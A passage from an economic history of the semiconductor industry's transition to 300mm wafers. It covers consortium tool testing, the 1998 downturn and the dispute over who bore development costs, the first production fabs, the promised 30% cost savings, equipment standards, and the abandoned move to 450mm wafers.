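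Individual chipmakers had another reason to run their own tests: a consortium could show that an etcher worked on a common test process, but not that it worked on the recipes each company kept secret. Motorola and Siemens belonged to I300I, yet they evaluated the tools on their Dresden pilot line again while making a 64-megabit memory chip there. *Evaluation techniques for 300-mm equipment* (Mautz, Morgenstern and Schuster, 2000) covers cost of ownership, automation and process capability for each group of tools, much the same subjects that I300I had covered. For etching, the line's engineers started from existing recipes that they had scaled up for the larger wafer, then used the memory chip to test how robust the results were, according to *Maturity assessment of 300-mm etch equipment* (Mautz and Morgenstern, 2000).

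The second test partly duplicated the first, but I300I could only tell a chipmaker which machines were worth trying, while the pilot line could show whether they worked together on a real product. Fewer weak machines reached the second, more expensive stage. Meanwhile, some large suppliers were taking over work from their customers. Applied Materials, the American toolmaker, was running some of the tests that chipmakers had usually done themselves.

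Pilot lines and new fabs also exposed faults that tests of single tools could miss. When Intel connected overhead vehicles to 300mm tools, it found that engineers could misread the standard for handing over a pod and that equipment sometimes changed several signals at once during the exchange. These findings led to five proposed clarifications of the standard. Contamination on the back of wafers also remained a problem. The common requirements limited it to 200 particles of 0.2 micron per wafer, but Patruno complained in 2000 that suppliers had largely neglected this limit in both their designs and their tests.

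Patruno also said the two consortia's demonstrations had proved that suppliers could keep to the 1.3 limit on price without losing speed or taking up more floor space. That claim was too broad, since Selete still listed the speed of lithography machines as a problem that year, but it is plausible for many of the other tools. SEMATECH later refined the maturity assessment and in 2012 applied it to tools for making stacked, three-dimensional chips.

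The results from the 1990s were soon out of date. I300I had tested tools at 250 and 180 nanometres, but by mid-1999 it was clear that some of the first 300mm fabs would open at 130 nanometres or below. Bakashi and colleagues acknowledged that suppliers would have to offer different machines from those they had demonstrated. Selete began a two-year programme for 130nm tools in April 2000, and the two sides planned to do some of the new testing jointly from late that year.

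## The 1998 slump and the dispute over who pays

When Intel and IBM led earlier changes of wafer size, they subsidised new tools and guaranteed to buy the ones that worked. For 300mm, as George describes it, chipmakers and suppliers agreed that suppliers would pay the entire cost of developing the tools, and chipmakers would pay to test and qualify them. Years of growth and mergers had made suppliers large enough to afford the development.

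Suppliers also paid for much of the testing, including most of the wafers used in I300I's trials. I300I offered no purchase guarantees comparable to those Intel and IBM had given. It could publish a timetable, but each member decided for itself when to build a fab. Suppliers would recover their money only if enough chipmakers kept to the timetable, and by early 1998 hardly any were.

### Production slips from 1998 to 2002

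In 1995 the industry aimed to start production in 1998. Later forecasts in Ham and colleagues, Dunn (1998), *News roundup*, and a report by the market research firm Dataquest (1999) kept moving the date back.

| Date of forecast | Pilot lines | Volume production | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | – | 1998 | George |
| November 1997 | Seven running in 1998 | 2000 | Ham and colleagues |
| January 1998 | Five in 1998, 13 in 1999 | 2000 | Dunn |
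| February 1998 | One or two in 1998, seven in 1999 | 2001 | Dunn |
| Mid-1998 | None running yet | 2002 | Ham and colleagues |
| 1999 | One built so far | About 2003 | Dataquest |

George Lee of SEMI made both forecasts from early 1998. In February he considered only one line certain, the one Motorola and Siemens were building in Dresden with government backing. NEC, Fujitsu and Hitachi had each put off their 300mm plans by about a year. Texas Instruments had built a new fab but left it empty while waiting for a complete set of tools.

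### Smaller circuits and fewer buyers

One reason for the delay was that 200mm fabs were improving faster than planners had expected. If every feature scales equally, moving from 0.25 to 0.18 micron shrinks a circuit to (0.18/0.25)² = 0.52 of its former area, so a 200mm wafer holds about 1.9 times as many copies of the same chip. That is close to the gain from moving to 300mm, and the chipmaker can keep most of its tools. Suppliers also found they could add some improvements meant for 300mm fabs, such as minienvironments, to 200mm ones.

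In June 1997, Intel indicated that it would start using 300mm wafers at 0.18 micron. Some months later, a spokesman said 0.13 micron was more likely, according to Solid State Technology's *Intel*. He mentioned the reuse of 200mm fabs and the difficulty of getting a full set of 300mm tools, only a handful of which were in the field. NEC likewise shifted its effort from larger wafers to smaller circuits.

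Smaller circuits also let existing fabs make more chips, which added to a glut. At a Dataquest seminar in July 1998, Hines (1998), in *Foundry Manufacturing*, estimated that foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, had 30–40% excess capacity. Hines's colleagues Clark Fuhs and Klaus-Dieter Rinnen expected memory chips to remain in oversupply until 2000. They also expected sales of wafer fab equipment to fall by 17% in 1998, whereas Dataquest had forecast 7% growth a year earlier.

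The Asian financial crisis, which began in Thailand in July 1997, also left many chipmakers short of money. Fuhs and Rinnen estimated that South Korean companies would invest $2.0 billion in 1998, down from $7.4 billion in 1996. Sales executives told Dunn that the three big Korean chipmakers had slashed their orders and were asking for free or cheap tools for research. Analysts had expected Japanese chipmakers to cut their budgets by about 10%, but Solid State Technology (1998) reported that by August the ten largest planned to cut theirs by 26%. Taiwan's TSMC, whose customers were mainly American and European, said it still intended to be among the first with a 300mm fab.

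### Tools with no buyers

In March, Hutcheson (1998) estimated in *The Chip Insider*, his newsletter at VLSI Research, that suppliers had already spent $4.4 billion on 300mm tools for 0.25 and 0.18 micron. He called the effort a "boondoggle" because chipmakers had largely decided to wait for 0.13 micron, and he predicted that suppliers would spend another $10.7 billion by 2001. His $4.4 billion estimate is close to the $4 billion the trade press reported that summer, but the $10.7 billion forecast looks too high. Suppliers were spending 4.2% of their revenue on 300mm development, so to spend that much they would have needed sales of about $255 billion in under four years. Even in their optimistic case, Fuhs and Rinnen expected sales of wafer fab equipment to reach only $18.4 billion in 1999.

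Silicon producers also faced financial risk. According to Hahn (2001) in *The 300 mm silicon wafer*, all the major ones began to invest once the consortia had chosen the new size. One of them, Komatsu Electronic Metals, planned to spend about $189 million on a plant that would eventually make 100,000 of the wafers a month.

Delay alone was expensive for suppliers. A supplier that had spent $25 million on a tool, and could have earned 10% a year on that money elsewhere, would have to recover $30.25 million if sales began two years late. It might also have to redesign the tool for smaller circuits before anyone would buy it. Ham and colleagues concluded that suppliers that had tried hardest to meet the original timetable were now worse off than those that had ignored it.

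Even without a slump, a supplier that finished early might have had to wait for the others, since a chipmaker can't open a fab without all its equipment. Suppose a fab needs 40 types of tool and each type has a 95% chance of being ready on the planned date. If the delays are independent, the chance that all 40 will be ready is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. George names lithography as the step where suppliers were least prepared, and argues that companies benefited from being last in the transition.

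### The suppliers' revolt

By the summer, Applied Materials, the largest toolmaker, expected its quarterly revenue to fall by 20% to $850 million, with new orders of no more than $675 million, Tech Monitor reported. On 30 June Hutcheson warned that Applied was about to leave I300I and take most of the other toolmakers with it. In his article, which appears in Chip History's *300mm Semiconductor Wafers and the revolution that almost wasn't* (1998), he wrote that Applied and Tokyo Electron together held $1.2 billion of unsold 300mm equipment, which he described as worthless. Suppliers were spending 5–10% of their revenue on 300mm programmes, he wrote, and would see no return until 2005 at the earliest.

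The immediate quarrel was over testing. I300I and several of its members said that the tools had failed their tests. They wanted more tests, at a cost of $1–2 million per tool, with suppliers providing the wafers. Suppliers wanted I300I to pay for the wafers and to postpone the tests until they had fixed the known faults. They also complained that the equipment for handling FOUPs was too slow for tools that processed more than 100 wafers an hour. One supplier wrote to Hutcheson that the automation standards kept changing, so companies were running costly reliability tests on designs they could not finalise. The supplier added that every chipmaker would repeat the evaluations anyway.

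Frank Robertson of I300I answered that some FOUP systems could handle more than 100 wafers an hour, and that only ion implanters were still hard to keep up with. He said the tests were needed to prove the pods were reliable and to find any remaining faults. Chipmakers suspected that suppliers were posturing, as they thought suppliers had since the early 1990s, and pointed out that three Applied executives were on a newspaper's list of the ten best paid in Silicon Valley.

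Hutcheson had written that things were going "swimmingly" at Selete, where the consortium paid for the wafers. Several readers disagreed. One said Selete had spent more than $10 million per tool and was also behind schedule. Another, apparently at a Japanese chipmaker, wrote that no Japanese manufacturer had the money to build a fab on Selete's timetable. A supplier found the two consortia about equally difficult and Selete more expensive to support.

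These letters were anonymous, and Hutcheson admitted that he had been deliberately provocative. But he identified a weakness in how I300I made decisions. Its staff could not publicly change a position until the members met, while individual members were holding their own talks with suppliers. Consensus had worked for the dimensions of a load port, which did not need monthly revision, but it was too slow for a timetable in a falling market.

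A reader at a foreign supplier complained instead that senior managers wanted to cut the 300mm budget after reading the newsletter, and warned Hutcheson that his forecasts could be self-fulfilling. In Farrell and Saloner's terms, each company was deciding whether to invest by guessing what the others would do, so a widely read prediction of failure could make failure more likely.

### The meetings of July 1998

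I300I met suppliers behind closed doors in mid-July at SEMICON West, the industry's trade show in California. Hutcheson's next reports, carried in Chip History's *300mm Semiconductor Wafers get a reprieve* (1998), cite a senior toolmaker executive who said that chipmakers had really listened to suppliers' grievances for the first time. The chipmakers agreed to look for new ways to finance 300mm and to reconsider the tests and the timetable. Applied said it would stay in I300I.

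Mark Melliar-Smith, the president of SEMATECH, conceded much of the suppliers' case in Solid State Technology's *Rapid innovation in spite of slow market* (1998). He said that demand for chips had grown more slowly than expected and 200mm fabs had improved more quickly, so there was no compelling reason to change wafer size yet. "We live or die together as an industry," he said. I300I would finish its demonstrations by mid-1999. From about the start of 1999, SEMATECH would also work with individual suppliers to improve their tools, providing money and a person for each one.

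This changed the original bargain slightly, because chipmakers would now help pay to improve the tools as well as test them. But the meeting reports mention no compensation for what suppliers had already spent and no commitment to buy. The talks continued, and by 2000 International SEMATECH was bringing senior executives from chipmakers and suppliers together three times a year to discuss the industry's economics. The two sides had also begun joint work on economic models. Suppliers had no such forum when they committed to 300mm in 1995.

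### Bridge tools

Suppliers still needed something to sell before the first 300mm fabs opened. Many turned to bridge tools, which a chipmaker could buy for 200mm wafers and later convert to 300mm. Norm Powell of the automation company Brooks told Irwin that suppliers had built advanced processes into their 300mm machines, and that when the transition stalled, chipmakers wanted the same processes for 200mm wafers. Existing 200mm tools could not provide them, so suppliers rushed to adapt the new machines to the smaller wafer. Some of the engineering in the unsold 300mm equipment was therefore useful, and the equipment was worth a little more than Hutcheson had said.

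Hutcheson proposed three criteria for a bridge tool. It had to be easy to upgrade, and when set up for 200mm wafers, it had to need less total floor space and have a lower total cost of ownership than existing 200mm tools for the same process step. For example, ten old machines of 5 square metres each take up 50 square metres. If eight bridge tools of 6 square metres each can do the same work, they take up 48 square metres and meet the floor space criterion.

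In July 1998 he listed eight qualifying models, from makers including Applied, Canon, ASML and Varian, although some entries were incomplete. Two were already on sale, and his list gave a conversion time of one day for two of the others. Some chipmakers had begun to buy bridge tools, partly because engineers found it easier to persuade managers to upgrade a 200mm fab than to build a new one.

Bridge tools made it less risky to move first. A chipmaker could buy one without knowing when its rivals would adopt 300mm, and a supplier could earn money from the design immediately while customers found its faults in production. Bakashi and colleagues explain that bridge tools had seemed unnecessary when everyone thought the transition was imminent. But a chipmaker might pay for an upgrade it never used. Powell also warned that some models might not work below 180 nanometres and would then be out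 of date before the 300mm fabs opened.

### Bad luck, bad management or a bad bargain

I300I formally ended its work on 30 June 1999. That month, Bakashi and colleagues acknowledged that the transition had been hard on suppliers, and concluded that business conditions, more than technical problems, determine when the industry changes wafer size. Intel's behaviour supports this. The same month, Intel was already planning for a recovery that had not yet reached the whole industry, and it announced that it was activating its 300mm programme. It would start production at 0.13 micron in 2002, about a year after introducing the same linewidth on 200mm wafers.

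But business conditions don't fully explain the delay. Intel had moved its 300mm start to the 0.13-micron generation before the worst of the slump, partly because it doubted that the tools would be ready. Selete's evaluations were late because suppliers had delivered machines late, so 1998 would have been a difficult date even in a good market. The slump explains why chipmakers stopped buying, but not why suppliers had to absorb most of the loss. Blaming the market also overlooks the role of the consortium that set the timetable.

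George puts more of the blame on the consortia. He criticises them for setting an overly ambitious date and for failing to agree on one lot size. At a SEMI meeting in February 1995, most companies wanted to keep lots of 25 wafers, but Motorola insisted on 13 and gradually began to act independently. He also objects that I300I, Selete and the Dresden pilot line each issued its own requirements. These disagreements added to suppliers' costs, but it is hard to see how they could have delayed volume production by four years. George was also arguing that a later move to 450mm could be much cheaper, which is easier to argue if the problems at 300mm were avoidable.

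His most convincing criticism concerns the choice of linewidth. The consortia told suppliers to begin with older processes, while those suppliers were developing 200mm tools for the newest ones. Starting with a familiar process probably made it easier to find faults caused by the larger wafer, but it left suppliers with machines that few chipmakers would want for a new fab. Hutcheson agreed in 2000 that suppliers had always aimed their early 300mm tools one generation behind the state of the art.

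Ham and colleagues focus on how the bargain distributed the losses. Sharing the risk worked as planned for chipmakers, and none suffered disproportionately. I300I's members lost little because they had "shifted virtually all of these risks to suppliers". Selete's members had paid for more of the work themselves and were left running an expensive clean room for a technology they did not yet need. The difference suggests that I300I's terms caused part of the suppliers' losses, since a consortium could choose to carry more of the cost.

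They also argue that a shared roadmap can increase risk. Companies that make separate forecasts are less likely to all be wrong in the same way. The 300mm plan led dozens of suppliers to prepare for the same date and the same linewidths, so one change in the market hurt them all. Dataquest went further and said the industry had "blindly developed" 300mm because it was the next great technology.

A fab needs all its tools at once, so suppliers could not have avoided this risk by choosing different dates. If half had aimed for 1998 and half for 2002, the first half would still have had to wait for the second. Suppliers could have designed more flexible tools from the start, as they later did with bridge tools, and chipmakers could have promised to cover part of the loss if they postponed orders. The agreements on carriers and load ports involved less of this risk, because a pod that fitted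 a load port in 1998 would still fit in 2002.

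## Production on 300mm wafers and the final bill, 2000 to today

### Who was first

Motorola and Siemens kept their Dresden pilot line running through the 1998 slump with money from the German federal government and the state of Saxony. Siemens's part passed to its former chip division, Infineon, which reports that the line began shipping 64-megabit memory chips to customers in September 1999. *Adventure of the first 300mm Pilot Line* (Peschke, 2000) dates the line's success to nine months after the tools were installed. The engineers had chosen to make memory chips, which tolerate some defects because they contain spare circuits that can replace faulty ones. A 200mm line on the same site was making the same chip, which helped the engineers solve problems faster.

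At least two companies claim the first volume production. Hitachi and the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC founded Trecenti Technologies in March 2000. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan calls Trecenti's fab the first to mass-produce chips on 300mm wafers, from March 2001. Nagahiro (2001), in *Tough competition ahead from new Japanese wafer fabs*, gives the fab's output that year as 7,000 wafers a month. Infineon says it was first, in Dresden at the end of 2001. Trecenti has the earlier date, so Infineon's claim holds only if 7,000 wafers a month was too few to count as volume production.

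The contract chipmakers also disagreed about who was first. TSMC (2000) announced in December 2000 that it was the first foundry to deliver 300mm wafers to customers, but they came from a pilot line. UMC (2001) called Trecenti the first foundry fab to deliver them. TSMC's first full-scale 300mm fab followed in August 2001, according to TSMC (2001). Intel (2001) reported that it made its first working chips on the new wafers in March 2001, in a development fab in Oregon. It began high-volume production in October 2002 at Rio Rancho, where it had led the change to 150mm wafers 18 years earlier. By 2005 all the major Japanese chipmakers had 300mm fabs running.

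The early fabs used few wafers. In Solid State Technology's *Evolving business strategies are key to an upbeat 300mm outlook* (2002), a manager at the wafer maker MEMC estimated that each chipmaker was using 5,000 to 15,000 production wafers a month. SEMI (2025) expected world capacity to grow 7% a year from the end of 2024, reaching 11.1 million wafers a month in 2028. That implies about 8.5 million at the end of 2024 and 9.7 million at the end of 2026, close to the 9.6 million SEMI (2023) forecast for 2026. Growth is now speeding up. Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026) reports that SEMI expects 13 new fabs or production lines to start up in 2026 and 23 in 2027.

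300mm became the mainstream size for chips at 90 nanometres and below, but chipmakers went on making sensors, power devices and older designs on 200mm wafers. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Equipment & Material* describes this as a difference from earlier transitions.

### The promised 30%

Most forecasts in the 1990s had put the saving at about 30% per chip. The first companies to use the new wafers repeated that number, but on very different evidence.

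| Company | Date | Saving per chip | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | March 2001 | 30% | Forecast made before volume production |
| TSMC | Early 2001 | 30% within two to three years | Forecast made while running a pilot line |
| Trecenti | 2001 | Some saving at 7,000 wafers a month, 30% at 40,000 | Its own current costs, then a forecast for a full fab |
| Infineon | December 2002 | Some saving at about 19,000 wafers a month, up to 30% at 28,000 | Its own cost per chip on each wafer size, then a forecast for a full fab |

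Infineon and Trecenti had found that a chip cost less on the larger wafer, but neither said by how much. The 30% saving was still a forecast in all four cases. Infineon (2002) needed a year of volume production before its chips became cheaper to make on the larger wafer. It also expected to save another 30% by shrinking its circuits from 0.14 to 0.11 micron, so anyone comparing its chip costs from 2001 and 2003 could easily have attributed savings from the shrink to the larger wafer.

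TSMC's figures show why the saving took time. Tsai, in *Taking IC manufacturing from 300mm pilot to production*, put the capital cost of a 300mm tool set at 1.2 to 2.0 times that of an equivalent 200mm set, and most of the tools ran at 70–90% of the speed of their 200mm counterparts. If the cost figure does not already allow for the lower speed, dividing cost by speed gives a ratio between about 1.3 (1.2/0.9) and about 2.9 (2.0/0.7). The chipmakers had wanted to hold this ratio to 1.3, and at 2.9 larger wafers would have saved nothing on equipment. Blank 300mm wafers cost seven or eight times as much as 200mm ones, though some wafer makers predicted that this would fall to 3.5 times within three years.

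The saving also depended on keeping the fab full. Chris Chi of UMC told Solid State Technology that a full 200mm fab would always beat a partly empty 300mm one. Mihir Parikh, chairman of the pod maker Asyst, put the break-even point at 15,000 to 20,000 wafers a month, which fits Infineon's experience. Trecenti said it managed with far fewer wafers because it had asked suppliers for simpler tools with half the throughput at half the cost.

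Dan Hutcheson of VLSI Research, whose talk Singer reports, thought the 30% was largely "a matter of faith". Planners got 30% out of their models, he said, because it was the number they had put in. He also argued that a fab with 500 tools and ten uncertain costs per tool has 5,000 sources of error, and that errors of 10% in each could throw the forecast off by 500%. That can't be right for costs that add up, because if every one were 10% too low, the total would be 10% too low, and errors in opposite directions would partly cancel. His example of a single large error is more convincing. Lithography tools had processed about 100 wafers an hour at 200mm, and planners expected 50 to 60 an hour at 300mm. By the time of his talk, the tools were processing 150.

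Intel's environmental claims were more specific. In 2001 it said 300mm production would use 40% less energy and water per chip. When it opened the Rio Rancho fab, Intel (2002) put the reductions compared with a 200mm plant at about 40% for energy, 42% for ultrapure water and 48% for emissions of volatile organic compounds. These figures were also projections, because the fab had only just started.

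### The suppliers' bill

According to George, VLSI Research surveyed equipment suppliers and put their spending on 300mm at $11.6 billion, compared with its figure of $1.3 billion for 200mm. The industry had predicted the cost of the change much more accurately than its date. Ham and colleagues had reported an expected cost of more than $10 billion, and SEMI had reported more than $14 billion, including materials.

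Suppliers spent in two waves, one before the slump and one after. They had built the first tools for 0.25-micron circuits, but chipmakers made that generation on 200mm wafers and moved to 300mm later, with smaller circuits. The industry therefore "actually designed two 300mm generations", as Hutcheson put it. George thinks the cost would not have risen ninefold if suppliers had developed the tools in a single wave. He is probably right, but duplication can't account for most of the increase. Hutcheson had estimated in March 1998 that suppliers had spent $4.4 billion so far. Subtracting all of that leaves $7.2 billion, still five and a half times the cost of 200mm. Suppliers spent more on the first generation after that date, but they also reused some of its engineering in bridge tools.

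Suppliers paid to develop the 300mm tools, then sold fewer of them. Hutcheson said that the industry shipped 800 to 1,200 lithography machines a year between 1995 and 2000, and about 500 a year after the change. The new machines' higher speed reduced demand further. A machine that processes 150 300mm wafers an hour covers 3.4 times the area of one that processes 100 200mm wafers, so a chipmaker with unchanged output would need only about 30% as many machines. Hutcheson said the machines had doubled in price because suppliers were selling half as many. That would leave revenue about the same, and suppliers would still have to recover their development costs.

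Suppliers also had fewer customers, so one chipmaker's bad year could decide the fate of a major wafer producer. A marketing executive at the wafer maker Wacker Siltronic told Solid State Technology in 2002 that more than 50 companies had 200mm lines, but only five to ten would have 300mm lines in the short and medium term.

By Hutcheson's account, total equipment sales had been flat since a peak of $50 billion in 2000, while chip sales grew. Starting from 2000 favors his case a little, because that was the top of the dot-com boom, but the pattern is what one would expect if chipmakers were getting more output from each dollar of equipment. George wrote in 2009 that suppliers were only then seeing a return on investments begun as early as 1993, and a later post on the industry site SemiWiki described them as only just getting through their development costs. After that experience, suppliers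 were unwilling to pay for 450mm.

Chipmakers had always said that demand for tools would recover, and it eventually did. Evertiq reports that SEMI forecasts $149 billion in spending on 300mm fab equipment in 2026, about three times the 2000 peak without adjusting for inflation. SEMI links the growth to AI and high-performance computing, which no supplier could have counted on in 1995. Cheaper chips may have helped create that demand, but nobody has separated their effect from other causes. A recovery two decades later was worth little to a company that had spent heavily in 1997.

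### What the standards can take credit for

There is good evidence that chipmakers adopted the standards. PDF Solutions reports that every 300mm fab now requires the GEM300 software standards, and Iwamoto's *300 mm Tape Frame FOUP Related Standards Published* describes standard FOUPs as widely used in the front end, where circuits are built on the wafer. TSMC chose SEMI's FOUP for its first 300mm fabs. It also chose transport equipment that followed International SEMATECH's compatibility guidelines because, according to Tsai, this would save integration and maintenance costs.

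Chipmakers did not all apply the standards in the same way, though. Norm Powell of Brooks told Irwin in 2000 that "each fab has its own spin on what is right". Chipmakers were choosing between infrared, barcode and radio systems for identifying carriers, and some used different systems in different fabs. An executive at the software company Cimetrix made a similar complaint about the software standards in 2002. Even equipment that fully complied did not always work together. Peter Gise of PRI Automation said that pods and load ports would have to become more forgiving, because strict compliance with SEMI's standards might not be enough.

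It is much harder to establish whether the standards made the transition cheaper, because nobody has built 300mm fabs without them. The change to 200mm wafers is a poor comparison. It involved less automation and cost a ninth as much, so comparing the totals would misleadingly suggest that standards raised costs.

The best evidence comes from chipmakers that departed from the standards. Powell described a new 300mm fab in Asia that specified detailed changes to the load port, some of which contradicted the standards. His company had to design, document and support a separate version for that one customer. Such custom versions also took longer to build and led to more manufacturing mistakes. The customer was otherwise buying much the same load port as everyone else, so the extra work came from its changes. Powell gave no amounts, and his company sold standard load ports, but it is clear enough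 that custom versions added work. If every chipmaker had ordered its own version, suppliers would have had to do this extra work many times over.

Peschke says the standards from I300I and Selete sped up work on the Dresden line by allowing suppliers to deliver all the tools at the same time. This is hard to reconcile with George's complaint that the line had its own requirements, unless the standards covered most of the equipment and special orders covered the rest.

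Once the tools existed, some chipmakers got them running quickly. TSMC began installing tools for its pilot line in July 2000 and delivered working chips in December, while Trecenti reached mass production in six months. Common load ports and pods probably helped. But Nagahiro describes an NEC plant for display driver chips that went from construction to mass production in six and a half months using older, hand-carried pods and some second-hand equipment. NEC had started with an existing building and installed the clean room section by section while construction continued. Sony and Trecenti also overlapped construction and installation, so good project management may explain much of the speed.

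Common standards also did not bring the transition forward. The industry had planned to start production in 1998, but the first volume fabs opened three years later. Standards could remove one reason to wait, the fear of buying incompatible tools, but chipmakers still did not need new fabs during the slump.

### The losing options

FOUPs eventually replaced open cassettes in Japan too. Nagahiro writes that Japanese companies "clung to open cassettes" after the rest of the world had moved to FOUPs, and blames the overconfidence they had acquired in the 1980s. By 2001 both Trecenti and Sony were using FOUPs in their new 300mm fabs, and the museum's account of the transition describes a general shift in Japan from open cassettes and floor vehicles to FOUPs. The 1997 compromise had let the holdouts change their minds without blocking the standard.

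The industry never formally chose between lots of 13 and 25 wafers, but the 25-wafer carrier remained the usual one. By 2001 Motorola, which had insisted on the smaller lots, was contracting out part of its production.

Chipmakers that wanted more flexibility found other ways to get it. Trecenti replaced batch processing, in which a furnace or bath treats many wafers together, with tools that process one wafer at a time. It said this cut processing time to between a third and a half of what other foundries needed. Batch furnaces remained popular for memory chips. Companies could also make small quantities of a chip without using a smaller carrier, because GEM300 lets a fab give each wafer in a carrier its own recipe.

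### A FOUP for sawn wafers

SEMI's committees still revise the 300mm standards and write new ones, without a consortia programme like that of the 1990s. One recent addition concerns the back end, where companies saw wafers into chips and package them. During sawing, the wafer sits on adhesive tape stretched across a frame. The frame is too wide for an ordinary FOUP, so back-end lines kept using open metal cassettes. As chips became more sensitive to particles, chipmakers wanted a sealed carrier in the back end too.

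A SEMI task force in Japan began work on one in July 2018. Sony's chip company and the toolmaker Tokyo Seimitsu led it, and more than 60 people took part from 30 companies, including chipmakers and packaging contractors from the United States and Taiwan. They debated the carrier's dimensions, the number of frames it should hold and the spacing of its slots, much as I300I and J300 had done for the original FOUP. The committee approved the result in April 2021, and SEMI published it that December as two standards, E184 and E185.

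The work took nearly three and a half years, although the task force could start from the existing FOUP design and did not have to wait for a new wafer size. Iwamoto, who helped lead the work for Sony, expects chipmakers and packaging contractors to adopt the new carrier. They have less freedom than the 300mm planners had in 1995, because their plants are already full of equipment that takes open cassettes.

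## The failed move to 450mm wafers, 2005 to 2017

Suppliers were still recovering their spending on 300mm tools when chipmakers began to plan the next wafer size. The industry's roadmap called for production on 450mm wafers in 2012, about a decade after the first 300mm fabs. At the end of 2005 ISMI, the manufacturing arm of SEMATECH, set up a 450mm programme for its 15 member chipmakers. ISMI staff explained why in *Developing a consensus-based plan for the next wafer size transition* (Solid State Technology, 2007). Their economic model predicted that costs would fall more slowly, mostly because circuits were shrinking more slowly, and larger wafers could make up some of the difference.

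### A plan based on the mistakes at 300mm

ISMI wanted to avoid asking suppliers for an entirely new set of machines at once. Under 300mmPrime, suppliers would first improve carriers, transport systems and tools for 300mm fabs, using designs they could later scale up to 450mm. The targets for 2012 were a 30% cut in cost and a 50% cut in the time a wafer spends in the fab. Chipmakers could use many of the improvements in their existing fabs, so suppliers would have something to sell even if the larger wafer came late. Suppliers had used bridge tools for the same purpose during the 1998 slump.

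ISMI's review of the 300mm transition also concluded that suppliers should have had more say in the planning. At the programme's launch, its director, Scott Kramer, told Solid State Technology (2006) to expect years of "dialogue, compromise, and consensus-building". ISMI and SEMI set up a joint team to study the economics, and SEMI organised a forum in which suppliers could agree on their own position. ISMI also wanted to test draft standards on prototypes because, its staff wrote, faults otherwise came to light only in working fabs and led to several rounds of expensive revision.

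In May 2008 the three chipmakers with the most to spend endorsed the date. *Intel, Samsung, TSMC Reach Agreement for 450mm Wafer Manufacturing Transition* (2008) announced that they would work with the rest of the industry to have everything needed for a pilot line ready in 2012. They expected shared standards and a shared timetable to cut development costs substantially. The announcement contained no budget or orders. Dan Hutcheson of VLSI Research, in the talk that Singer reports, joked that a press release was "a lot cheaper than cutting a $5B check". The companies also said they would keep reviewing the date.

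The standards came quickly. SEMI published the first one for 450mm in 2008, a specification for wafers used to test handling equipment. By February 2015 it listed 19 published documents for the new size and 11 more drafts or revisions in progress. They covered a load port and a 450mm FOUP, but no open cassette for bare wafers, which firms had argued over at 300mm.

### Where the 32% came from

The table below breaks ISMI's forecast of a 32% saving per chip into the items that George lists. The last column is a calculation of what each item would contribute to the cost of a chip if the same chip cost 100 on a 300mm wafer.

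| Item | Share of cost at 300mm | Cost per wafer at 450mm | Cost per chip at 450mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 50% | 1.3 times | 28.3 |
| Utilities and maintenance | 19% | 1.3 times | 10.7 |
| Blank wafer | 7% | 5.5 times | 16.7 |
| Labour and other materials | 24% | 1.3 times | 13.6 |
| Total | 100% | 1.6 times | 69.3 |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the first two figures in its row, divided by 2.3, the factor by which chips per wafer increase. For equipment, that is 50 × 1.3 / 2.3, or 28.3. The total implies a saving of 31%. ISMI probably calculated its 32% from unrounded figures.

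Equipment accounts for nearly 22 of the 31 points saved. Utilities and maintenance fall because the fab has fewer machines to run and repair, although each is larger and more complicated. Labour also falls because there are fewer machines, and ISMI expected each to need the same number of people as before. The blank wafer, by contrast, rises from 7% of a chip's cost to about 24%.

The forecast is sensitive to the equipment cost multiplier. If 450mm tools cost 1.8 times as much instead of 1.3, the saving drops to 20%, and at about 2.7 times it disappears. Using one multiplier for all equipment was also doubtful. Shang-Yi Chiang, who ran research and development at TSMC, recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022) that the Dutch lithography company ASML expected no saving on its scanners, because they still had to expose every chip. If scanners make up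 a quarter of the equipment cost and save nothing per chip, the total saving is about 25%.

A working group of SEMI's suppliers studied the change in 2008 and found little net benefit. Its members had an obvious interest in that finding, and George describes SEMI's analyses as an attempt to steer the industry away from 450mm. But the suppliers also counted the cost of developing the tools, which ISMI's table leaves out. The table shows what chipmakers would pay for tools, and if those prices did not cover the development cost, part of the chipmakers' saving would be the suppliers' loss. On ISMI's figures, chipmakers would have to produce 77% more chips (2.3/1.3 = 1.77) before their equipment spending returned to its earlier level.

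Hutcheson trusted neither side's forecast. His arithmetic on how errors add up was weak, but he had examples of planners getting single items badly wrong. One was the time a wafer spends in the fab, which fell from 8 to 12 weeks at 200mm to 4 to 8 weeks at 300mm. Both this and the speed of lithography tools turned out better than planners expected, so his examples don't particularly support the pessimists. But they show why a supplier would hesitate to spend hundreds of millions of dollars based on a forecast 32% saving that would go to someone else.

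Estimates of the total development cost varied even more. George notes that another ninefold increase, like the one from 200mm to 300mm, would bring the cost above $100 billion, though he thinks this unlikely. Hutcheson thought $5–10 billion would be enough if the industry organised the work well. He proposed that several chipmakers each pay about 20% of the cost of a shared test fab and buy its output at a discount, as the founders of the first foundries had done. He said it had not worked to have one company pay for everything, or to have a consortium leave the bill to suppliers.

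### Was it a prisoner's dilemma?

George called the suppliers' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which police question two suspects separately and each gets a lighter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Both therefore betray, and end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. For suppliers, keeping quiet meant refusing to develop 450mm tools. If all of them refused, they could keep selling more of the less productive 300mm machines. But any one of them might develop the new tools in secret and take its rivals' customers, and George suspected that many were secretly developing them while publicly opposing the change.

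His own description doesn't fit the name "prisoner's dilemma". A suspect who betrays a silent partner always gains, but a supplier that develops 450mm tools alone loses its investment, because a fab needs a complete set of tools.

Two rival makers of etchers illustrate the difference. The table shows their profits, which are invented, in millions of dollars. Each maker earns $1 billion if the industry stays at 300mm, and developing a 450mm etcher costs $300 million.

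| Choice of the two suppliers | All other tools are ready | Some other tool is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| One develops | 1,400 for the developer, 200 for the rival | 700 for the developer, 1,000 for the rival |
| Both develop | 600 each | 700 each |

If all the other tools are ready, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by developing an etcher, whatever its rival does, so both develop one and end up with $600 million each instead of $1 billion. If another tool is missing, each does better by refusing. A supplier that doesn't know whether the other tools will be ready should develop the etcher only if it thinks the chance is above three in seven, or about 43%, whether or not its rival develops one.

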